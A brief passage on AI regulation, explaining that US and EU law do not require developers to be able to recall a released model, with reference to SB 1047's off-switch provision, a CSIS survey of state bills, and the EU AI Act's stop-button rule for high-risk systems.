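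No law in force in the United States or the EU appears to require developers to show that they can take a model back before they release it. SB 1047 as introduced came close. It required developers to have an off switch in place before training and to keep it until they judged the model safe, but even the bill's weaker final version never became law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank survey of legislation up to June 2026, found that the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice had become law.

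The EU AI Act will have a partial equivalent from December 2027, when providers of high-risk systems for the uses listed in Annex III will have to build in a stop button or something similar and assess their compliance before they sell the system. But the button is for the deployer's staff, and the provider will not have to show that it could take the system back from its customers.
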